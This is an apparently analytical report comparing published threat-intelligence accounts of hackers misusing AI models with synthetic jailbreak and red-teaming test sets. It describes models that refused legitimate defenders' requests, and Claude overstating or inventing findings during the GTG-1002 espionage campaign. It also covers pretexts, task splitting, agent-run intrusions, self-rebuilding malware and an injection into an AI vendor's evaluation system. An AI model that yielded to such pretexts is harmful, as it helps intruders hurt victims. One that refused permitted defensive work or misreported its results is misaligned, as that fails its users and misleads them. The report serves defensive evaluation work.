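# Comparing reports of real cyber misuse of AI models with synthetic attack sets

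## Real misuse reports, synthetic attack sets and the question that joins them

Companies that develop AI models have two main sources of evidence about how hackers misuse the models. They catch and ban some hackers on their own services, then publish what those hackers did in misuse reports, also called threat-intelligence reports. Before releasing a model, the companies also attack it themselves using synthetic attack sets, which are collections of harmful requests or whole sessions that researchers wrote or another model generated.

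Scores on synthetic attack sets appear in the safety documents for a new model and form a good part of the case for releasing it. Their usefulness depends on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble those that state and criminal hackers carry out. Misuse reports are the obvious source for checking this resemblance, but the comparison is hard because neither the reports nor the synthetic sets are a fair sample of real misuse.

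### What investigators see

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published misuse reports since February 2024. By the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and described more than 40 networks of accounts, run by propagandists and scammers as well as hackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on a similar range of misuse. Its latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, only one of which is cyber operations.

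The companies' own investigators write the reports of real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators work. When a detection tool, a partner or a public source flags some activity, they examine it to work out what the actor was doing and how. They identify the actor where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its defences and, when relevant, shares what it learned with governments and other firms.

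These people have unusual access to the actor's prompts, the model's replies and account data such as registration addresses and hours of activity. If the actor ran the model as an agent, which acts through other software as well as answering questions, the logs can also include its tool calls, the instructions it sent to that software. OpenAI describes each of its cyber cases under four headings: the actor, the behaviour, the completions (what the model produced) and the impact. In one case, an email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. This helped connect the account to a group that outside security firms were already tracking.

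A developer can see only what happens on its own service. OpenAI could not verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did with the code ChatGPT gave it. It saw another group look into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not tell whether the group went ahead. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that actors may use different models at different points in their work, so one developer's report may cover only part of an operation.

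Investigators also choose what to publish. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is broader. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse over one year, but leaves out banned accounts with too little detail to classify. Misuse reports are therefore good evidence that hackers do a particular thing, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it.

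### What a synthetic attack set tests

The simplest synthetic attack set is a list of prompts. A tester runs each prompt against the model, and a grader (often another model) decides whether the reply gives harmful help. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that get harmful help. Developers often publish the reverse, the percentage that the model refused.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes a fixed list of this kind. Its prompts are jailbreaks, inputs built to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. OpenAI generated them by running attacker models, which are language models that write attacks, against older GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker. OpenAI's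 *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed list of attacks cannot react to the model's answers, so OpenAI also used automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks, reads each reply and changes its approach over several turns. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model's chance of succeeding across a hundred attempts would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A model that refuses 99% of single attacks can therefore score well per attempt but poorly over a hundred attempts.

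Which safeguards are switched on also matters. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Trained refusals are one layer. Classifiers, separate systems that inspect requests and replies, are another, and a probe is a small classifier that needs little compute and reads the model's internal activations. Account bans and identity checks are further layers. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so those scores describe only one layer.

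In Anthropic's published tests, the safeguards around Claude Fable 5 blocked every offensive cyber task when testers did not try to evade them, SC Media reported. Automated red teaming over 400 turns, with the ability to rewind after a block, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the tasks were mostly simple and "not representative of real cyber usage". OpenAI similarly warns that the prompts in its fixed list were meant to beat earlier models, and that those models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic. Neither company's percentages can therefore be read as the share of real hackers that its safeguards would stop.

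### The stages of an intrusion

To compare the two sources, an analyst needs a common vocabulary for what hackers do. Suppose a criminal wants a retailer's customer records. The criminal studies the retailer's staff and systems (reconnaissance), sets up an imitation login page (resource development) and gets an employee to type a password into it (initial access). Once inside, the criminal looks around (discovery), steals more passwords (credential access) and moves from the employee's laptop to the database server (lateral movement). Finally, the criminal gathers the records (collection) and sends them out (exfiltration).

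The terms in brackets are tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, credential access is a tactic, and extracting stored passwords from a compromised machine is a technique for achieving it. The way one group does this, with its own choice of tools, is a procedure. MITRE draws the entries mainly from public reports of intrusions. The tactics have no fixed order, since an intruder may return to discovery many times, whereas the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into ordered phases.

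MITRE revises the catalogue twice a year, so an analyst who labels reports with one version and a test set with another will find differences that come only from the change in labels. Guru and colleagues used version 18, which had 14 tactics. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026 with 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The number of tactics rose because version 19 split "defence evasion" into stealth, which covers hiding from defenders, and defence impairment, which covers breaking their security tools, according to the April edition of *Updates* (2026).

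ATT&CK has a more basic limit for this purpose, because it catalogues what an attacker does to a victim but not how the attacker talked a model into helping. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 of their observations into the catalogue. What set the most dangerous actors apart was the scaffold, the code and tools around a model that let it carry out many steps by itself, and they found no entries for this. MITRE has since added some AI-enabled techniques.

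### Why cyber requests are hard to judge

People also carry out most steps of an intrusion for legitimate reasons. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and analysts take malware apart to learn how to block it. Cybersecurity therefore involves many dual-use requests, meaning requests that both attackers and defenders have reason to make.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how requests can move from harmless to harmful in small steps. A user asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors, which helps no attacker. If the user asks for common security flaws instead, the request could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. If the user also asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the model is being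 asked to do the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find vulnerable targets and run the exploit against them, little is left for a human to do.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Lateral movement counts as high-risk dual use because penetration testers do it in their ordinary work. According to Anthropic, honest and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Users can state both in a prompt but can't prove them there. Anthropic therefore makes part of the decision outside the conversation, through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers of access since October 2026. Security professionals who prove their identity through the program get looser safeguards on several Claude models.

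Judging requests by wording alone also leads models to refuse defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests stating that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not, possibly because attackers so often make the same claim. When the researchers removed the claim from refused prompts and tried them again, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the prompts that the models had accepted the first time were not retested.

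Those models are now old, but the trade-off persists. In tests on its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

### Harmful task and attack style

Hackers make use of the overlap. When ChatGPT refused the Russian-speaking developer's direct requests for malicious code, the developer asked for building blocks instead. OpenAI described these as not inherently malicious and thought the developer probably assembled them elsewhere. The harmful task was to make password-stealing malware, and the attack style, or how the request reached the model, was a series of ordinary programming questions.

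The style of a request can determine whether a model complies, even when the task stays the same. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to collect likely password files from a company's cloud storage and then erase the logs. The versions differed only in their opening lines, but all three models refused one and complied with the other.

Whether a test set resembles real misuse therefore depends on whether it contains both the harmful tasks that real actors pursue and the ways they present those tasks.

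An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A gang wants the patient records of a chain of dental clinics. It needs a model to provide a survey of the clinics' exposed systems, a way in through an old software flaw, a tool to collect passwords and a script to copy the records out. Its members use a pretext, a false but plausible reason for a request, by claiming to be security consultants working for the clinics. They also use task splitting, dividing the job into steps that each look harmless, and spread the steps over nine sessions and two accounts.

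Suppose a test set has 400 prompts, 100 for each of the gang's four tasks. Each prompt uses role-play and asks for a whole task in one message. The set covers all four tasks but neither of the gang's styles, so a model could refuse every prompt and still help the gang in every session.

Another attack set contains long conversations in which users posing as consultants ask for one small step at a time. Every conversation leads to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The conversations match the gang's styles but leave out most of its tasks. A classifier trained to detect file-locking code would score well on this set and might never flag a script that copies patient records.

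Merging the sets does not solve the problem. The merged set has all four tasks and both styles, so it would look complete to anyone who counted tasks and styles separately. But it still has no conversation in which someone posing as a consultant asks, piece by piece, for the means to take the records.

### What a mismatch costs

When real actors do something that the test set lacks, a high refusal rate may falsely assure the developer. It may then release the model or relax another safeguard because the model refused attacks that its adversaries do not use. OpenAI recognises in its plans for Astra that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. A list of single prompts cannot test for that, even if more prompts are added.

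The opposite mismatch, a set with many attacks that few people attempt, wastes effort. Researchers spend their time patching those attacks, and the score can improve without progress against common ones. The mismatch may also hinder defenders. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, a buffer it calls the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin around an attack that hardly anyone attempts hinders honest users a good deal while adding little protection.

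Rarity alone is a poor reason to drop an attack from a test set. Only 54 of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude for lateral movement, but those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. An attack may also be rare because a safeguard already stops it, and hackers could return to it if a later model let it through. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to make sure they still failed.

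## Collecting the cases: what state and criminal actors did with the models

Comparing a test set with real misuse requires a list of cases drawn from the misuse reports. Few of the reports give the same facts in the same order. One mentions a hacker's weak encryption, for example, and another reproduces the structure of a ransom note. Every case in the list therefore needs the same fields: the actor, its goal, the stages of the intrusion in which the model was used, how much the model did by itself, which model it was, and the outcome.

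### What counts as a case

A case is one operation by one actor, however many accounts or victims it involved. Counting publications or labels would inflate the list, because the same actor or malware can appear under more than one name. Anthropic labels actors that misuse AI with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group". In November 2025 it reported on a group it called GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is almost certainly the same group with an extra zero. Google calls one piece of malware PROMPTSTEAL, while CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, calls it LAMEHUG.

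Every instalment of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* has the same main title, so the analyst has to search by subtitle, such as "From Prompting to Autonomy" for the instalment on autonomous attacks. Malpedia, a malware catalogue kept by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, indexes Anthropic's reports by actor label, which helps the analyst locate them. The analyst still has to read the reports, because the index can miss important actors. Its entry for the September 2026 report lists 37 labels but leaves out GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group covered first in the report's cyber section.

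Two OpenAI reports add no malware or intrusion cases to the list, so they can't settle whether hackers gained new abilities in 2026. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers scams and influence operations, along with one group of accounts that collected information about Americans and drafted emails resembling social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up access or information. The "cyber special operations" it describes are a Chinese campaign to harass and discredit critics. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, deals only with propaganda.

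An analyst should also leave out cases in which the actor never used the model. Anthropic's systems banned two accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned two others without sending a prompt. The safeguards worked, but there were no requests to compare with a test set.

Most of the activity in the reports falls into three levels of autonomy, and a single operation can include all three. In assistance, the model explains things or writes text and code, and a person uses the results elsewhere. In directed execution, the model runs commands on real systems while a person chooses the targets and the main steps. In orchestration, software assigns tasks to one or more models, collects the results and starts the next step, and a person intervenes at only a few points.

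The outcome field should list separately the organisations an actor targeted, those it broke into, and anything it only claimed. The model field should allow several names, since one actor may use several models.

### Assistance with familiar work

Most of the hackers in the 2025 reports wanted help with programming and writing. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to build Windows malware that OpenAI named ScopeCreep. The actor hid it in a fake copy of an aiming aid for video games. The malware was designed to steal saved passwords and session data and send the actor an alert. ChatGPT wrote and debugged parts of the malware in small steps. When it crashed, the actor pasted the error messages and code into the chat, which revealed the operation's live servers to OpenAI. OpenAI worked with the code host to remove the fake tool and saw no sign that it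 had spread widely.

The same report covers accounts linked to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two hacking groups that outside researchers attribute to China. Their operators asked for scripts to guess passwords on file servers and scan for open ports, and they gathered public information about American military networks and satellite communications. One of them was looking into a loop in which a language model would read the results of a network scan, propose a command, receive its output and propose another. This was still research in June 2025, but by September a different Chinese group was running a broadly similar system against live targets.

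OpenAI's October 2025 report adds two groups to the Russian-speaking malware developer described earlier. Korean-language operators drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency and worked on code to extract passwords saved in browsers. Their activity overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models generated the malware used in it. Chinese-language operators wrote polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, in Chinese, English and Japanese. They were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated, because they discussed details of encryption but protected their traffic with a single fixed key.

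In both 2025 reports OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these actors new offensive capabilities. In October it added that the models had consistently refused openly malicious requests. But hackers can gain a good deal from help that isn't new. A group that uses a model to write a convincing email in Japanese saves time and probably improves its chances, even if a translator could have done the same job. Ordinary debugging, translation and email drafting therefore belong among the harmful tasks in a test set.

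Google found similar misuse of its model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a suspected Chinese actor who used Gemini from reconnaissance to data exfiltration. The actor relied on it most noticeably for cloud systems it didn't know well. An Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, had previously used public hacking tools and turned to Gemini for research as it began to build its own. The group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. A North Korean group researched where cryptocurrency wallets store their data and generated messages to lure victims.

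This kind of help can extend across a whole intrusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese actor who used Claude for nine months while attacking critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Claude contributed to 12 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, as technical adviser, programmer and analyst. The actor appears to have compromised telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. This is one of the broadest cases on record by number of tactics, but Anthropic describes the model as an assistant throughout, so breadth and autonomy need separate fields.

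Two smaller cases in the same report involve people who made, or hoped to make, a living from malware. A seller in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption or evasion features alone. A Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but left the implementation to Claude. Samples of this developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Both cases fall under the resource development stage, and the reports give little information about eventual victims.

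### Malware that calls a model

In all these cases, a person was the intermediary between the model and the victim. Google's November 2025 report also describes malware that contacts a model while running.

APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against targets in Ukraine. The malware was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open Chinese model hosted by Hugging Face, for commands to collect system information and copy documents. It ran the returned commands without human review and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

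In PROMPTSTEAL, the attackers had already chosen the task and written the requests, so the model only supplied a few commands that they could have written into the program themselves. This makes PROMPTSTEAL hard to place on the autonomy scale, because no person reviewed the model's output but the model made few decisions.

Google sorted its examples by whether anyone had used them. QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' access tokens, was in real use. It also directed AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. PROMPTFLUX was experimental. Its author designed it to get new versions of its own code from Gemini to evade antivirus software, but part of the self-rewriting function was switched off and the program could not compromise a network. PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware program that used a model to generate its scripts, was a proof of concept. Counting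 all three as attacks would overstate how much malware of this type hackers were using in 2025.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's August 2025 report also describes a case where the model worked inside victims' networks. A cybercriminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

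The operator supplied a file of preferred methods and priorities, along with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code then did much of the practical work:

- It scanned thousands of remote-access points and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology.
- During live intrusions it identified important servers, extracted passwords and advised on how to move further into the network.
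- It wrote disguised versions of a tool for carrying hidden traffic, and tried other approaches when security software caught the first ones.
- It organised the stolen records, which included medical, financial and defence information.
- It studied victims' finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote ransom notes for each of them.

The criminal didn't lock any files and relied only on the threat of publication. In the notes, the criminal gave victims 48 to 72 hours and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says in its summary that demands occasionally went above $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid, so the outcome field should hold the theft and the demands, with the proceeds marked as unknown.

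The autonomy is harder to code. According to the August report, Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Anthropic's November report, looking back on the same campaign, says that humans remained very much in the loop and started from network access they had already obtained. Directed execution seems the best fit, but two careful coders could disagree, so an analyst should record the reason for the choice.

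### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days.

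The group had built a framework around Claude Code that broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The instances used mostly ordinary open-source penetration testing programs, which they reached through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. The group's own engineering connected these programs and kept track of the attack across sessions that could last several days. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

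A person started each campaign by naming a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, often for several targets at once, and looked for weaknesses. In one case it found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then reported to a human operator and asked for permission to use it. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems and worked out which accounts gave access to which systems. At one technology company it searched databases, extracted account records, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It documented its work throughout. Anthropic saw signs that the group then passed its access on to other teams.

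Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Its two worked examples give a sense of the division:

| Task | Claude's time | Human's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

In these examples, humans supplied between 1% and 14% of the total time, but they made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. The 80% to 90% figure is an estimate of activity based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't measure responsibility for the result.

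Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Exploits for unknown flaws

In 2026 the reports began to show AI helping with the harder task of finding software flaws that nobody had fixed. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described the previous quarter's gains as productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The May instalment, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described a move towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models in hackers' work. It drew on Google's incident investigations and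 wider research as well as activity in Gemini, so its evidence is not limited to one developer's accounts.

May also brought the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw before the software's maker has released a fix. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use it widely, and Google's discovery may have prevented that. Larsen (2026), a member of the Google team, identifies the user as a cybercriminal in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*. The case belongs in the list, but AI's involvement is Google's assessment, and a plan for a mass attack is not evidence of victims.

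Anthropic's September 2026 report describes similar work on a larger scale by a group labelled GTG-10007. The group's operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates studying computing. They set up workflows in which AI agents took apart the software of network and security appliances, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, of the kind companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them itself.

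GTG-10007 also attacked live systems, targeting about 50 organisations in education, energy, healthcare, finance and other sectors, as well as government agencies. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and saved records let them resume a campaign in the next session. The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, gained access to a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Separately, 13 agents ran unattended on a schedule to collect public military and government material. This is open-source intelligence gathering, and most of it required no intrusion, so it should have its own entry under stages.

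People still did some of the work by hand, and according to Anthropic, all of it targeted victims inside China. The figure of 50 therefore includes both organisations that agents scanned or tried to exploit and others to which a person gave sustained attention.

### Espionage with self-repairing tools

GTG-20006 is the September report's main state case. Anthropic calls the actor's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* (2026), the US government has linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor field should record these links separately so that a reader who disputes one can still use the rest of the case.

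The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, along with companies in the drone industry. It used AI to find targets, register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator mostly adjusted the written instructions for these workflows. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks under the operator's direction.

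The most unusual part was how the group maintained its malware. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's tools. If so, they changed and rebuilt the tools until the products no longer recognised them. Defenders normally create work for spies each time they learn to recognise a tool, because someone has to write a new one. Anthropic argues that the agents' loop shifts the work back to the defenders, at least in theory.

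The group used stolen access to cloud email to take mail from at least eight organisations, and it exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It copied a complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach particular hotel guests, it also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described that hotel method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its account supports one part of the case from outside Anthropic, but a collection that uses both accounts could count the same operation twice.

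### Criminals and a lone hacktivist

The label GTG-50014 covers several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The groups used different tools, but they all searched for passwords and access tokens that companies had left exposed, tested them, used the working ones to get in, and then immediately targeted customer databases.

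One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for such secrets. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a different intrusion, someone used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

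Anthropic reports that the operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The operators also claimed that, at an energy company, they could control the charging current of customers' home car chargers. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and the list should do the same.

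GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, first targeted hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by extorting the victim or selling the data. It then targeted the AI industry, planting malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. This exposed the vendor's keys for several AI services. A follow-up campaign used similar methods against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

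GTG-50020's agents tested websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision. The actor used an open-source penetration-testing platform, so it didn't have to build its own framework as GTG-1002 had. The operation partly succeeded, so coding it as "blocked" because the actor never reached the model would leave out the earlier theft and the stolen keys.

The last actor, GTG-50029, was a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the actor had broken into at least 14 of them. The actor used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. A political campaign platform lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

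The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. Claude also helped build a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older breaches. The hacktivist published it on the dark web so that anyone could look up people linked to the political movement by name. Much of the harm to individuals probably came from these steps after the intrusion itself, which a record that stops at exfiltration would miss.

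### From assistance to orchestration

The table lists the same fields for each of the main cases. "Broad" means the model worked on most stages of the attack, from reconnaissance to data exfiltration.

| Case | Actor | Goal | Model's stages | Autonomy | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep, 2025 | Russian-speaking malware author | Steal passwords and session data | Resource development | Assistance | ChatGPT | Some samples in circulation, no wide spread seen |
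| Vietnam campaign, 2025 | Chinese actor | Probable espionage | 12 of 14 tactics | Assistance | Claude | Telecoms and government databases apparently compromised |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | APT28, backed by Russia's government | Steal documents in Ukraine | Discovery, collection | Unattended, with fixed requests | Qwen2.5-Coder | Used in live operations |
| GTG-2002, 2025 | Cybercriminal | Extortion | Broad, plus ransom notes | Directed execution | Claude | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
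| GTG-1002, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Espionage | Broad | Orchestration | Claude | About 30 targeted, a handful entered |
| GTG-20006, 2026 | Suspected Russian state group | Espionage | Broad | Directed execution, some unattended loops | Claude | Over 20 targeted, mail taken from at least eight |
| GTG-50014, 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Theft and extortion | Broad | Orchestration | Claude | Over a terabyte from one victim, about 200 customers' data through another |
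| GTG-10007, 2026 | Chinese-speaking group | Espionage and exploit development | Broad, plus flaw research | Orchestration, some manual intrusions | Claude | About 50 targeted, data or access gained at three or more |
| GTG-50020, 2026 | Russian-speaking criminal actor | Extortion, then access to AI models | Broad | Orchestration | Claude | 26 gigabytes from one victim, about 30 AI companies attacked |
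| GTG-50029, 2026 | French-speaking hacktivist | Expose political opponents | Broad, plus a search engine | Orchestration | Claude | At least 14 of 42 targets entered |

The outcome column can't be used to rank the actors by success rate. GTG-50029 broke into a third of its tracked targets, but for GTG-20006 "targeted" can mean anything from being named in a plan to having a mailbox compromised. The model column is also imprecise for the 2026 cyber cases, because Anthropic names the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families without saying which version was used for what. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

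In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had not executed any of the Russian-speaking malware developer's tools. In most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, however, the model either executed the attack or coordinated it. Google reported a similar change that month. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises Google's findings as a move by spies and criminals from basic prompting to agent-based workflows. Anthropic's cases show that state groups, criminal gangs and a single activist could all use models to execute or coordinate attacks within a year of GTG-1002, but the cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the change is.

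The requests that reach the model have changed too. ScopeCreep's developer typed a question about a bug and read the answer. In GTG-1002 and GTG-10007, a lead system wrote many of the requests, drawing on saved notes about passwords, targets and progress. A prompt from such a session may be a short technical instruction that no person wrote. Synthetic sets that consist of questions from imaginary hackers resemble the earlier cases much more than the later ones.

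Some newer workflows also checked the model's work. GTG-50020's system retested each finding before adding it to a report, GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence, and GTG-50029 had agents vet findings from different models. Anthropic doesn't say that these actors were responding to the false results that had troubled GTG-1002, but the checks address that weakness. Safeguard plans that rely on the model's errors to slow attackers down have less support after the 2026 cases than they had in November 2025.

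According to Anthropic, the attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 found new software flaws, but breaking in through such flaws is an old method. AI mainly reduced the skilled labour an attack required, which let one person handle more victims.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Greater autonomy didn't always mean greater harm. Several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September report came from operations that a person directed at every step, so a test set that reserved its most severe scenarios for autonomous agents would understate the severity of some of the worst real cases.

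## Recording how the actors got the models to help

The case list so far records what each actor wanted and what a model did to help. A test designer also needs to know how the actor asked and whose account the request came through. Investigators usually mention these details only in a sentence or two of a longer report on an intrusion, if they mention them at all, so the same reports are worth rereading for attack style and access alone.

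Each case therefore gets two more fields. Attack style covers everything the model can read: the request, any story that comes with it, and any files that the actor's software adds. Access covers how the actor reached the model, including whose key or account it used. An analyst should mark a kind of style or access as reported only when investigators describe it, and as reported absent only when they rule it out or publish a request that lacks it. Everything else is "not stated". For example, an actor who got Claude to rebuild malware may have done so without telling it a story.

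### Requests that needed no disguise

Many requests were ordinary. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May 2026 that hackers most often use models as other people do, for research and fixing technical problems. Google's November 2025 report said one North Korean group had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. In February 2026, Google reported that another group, known for posing as corporate recruiters, had looked up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. There is little reason for a model to refuse such requests without information about who is making them.

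Other requests were technical and dual-use, but the actors still didn't need to disguise them. The Korean-language operators whom OpenAI banned in 2025 asked about reading passwords saved in browsers and intercepting Windows functions, which legitimate developers also do. Google reported that someone probably linked to APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, repeatedly gave Gemini the documentation for open-source tools and asked for explanations and examples of their use.

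Malware can also send undisguised requests. HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a small program that downloads and runs a file. Google thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the request malicious without knowing about the malware. PROMPTSTEAL's requests for commands to copy documents were also undisguised. Google published requests from both programs, so an analyst can check that they contain no false story, which is possible in few other cases.

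The reports contain fewer examples of openly harmful requests that succeeded. OpenAI's models refused the Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, which record what a person types. PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished experiment, sent Gemini an open request for code to evade antivirus software, but Google does not say whether Gemini returned anything useful.

### Pretexts

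Actors whose requests looked suspicious often gave a false reason for them. In GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, the operators claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The role-play worked until the sustained activity triggered detection.

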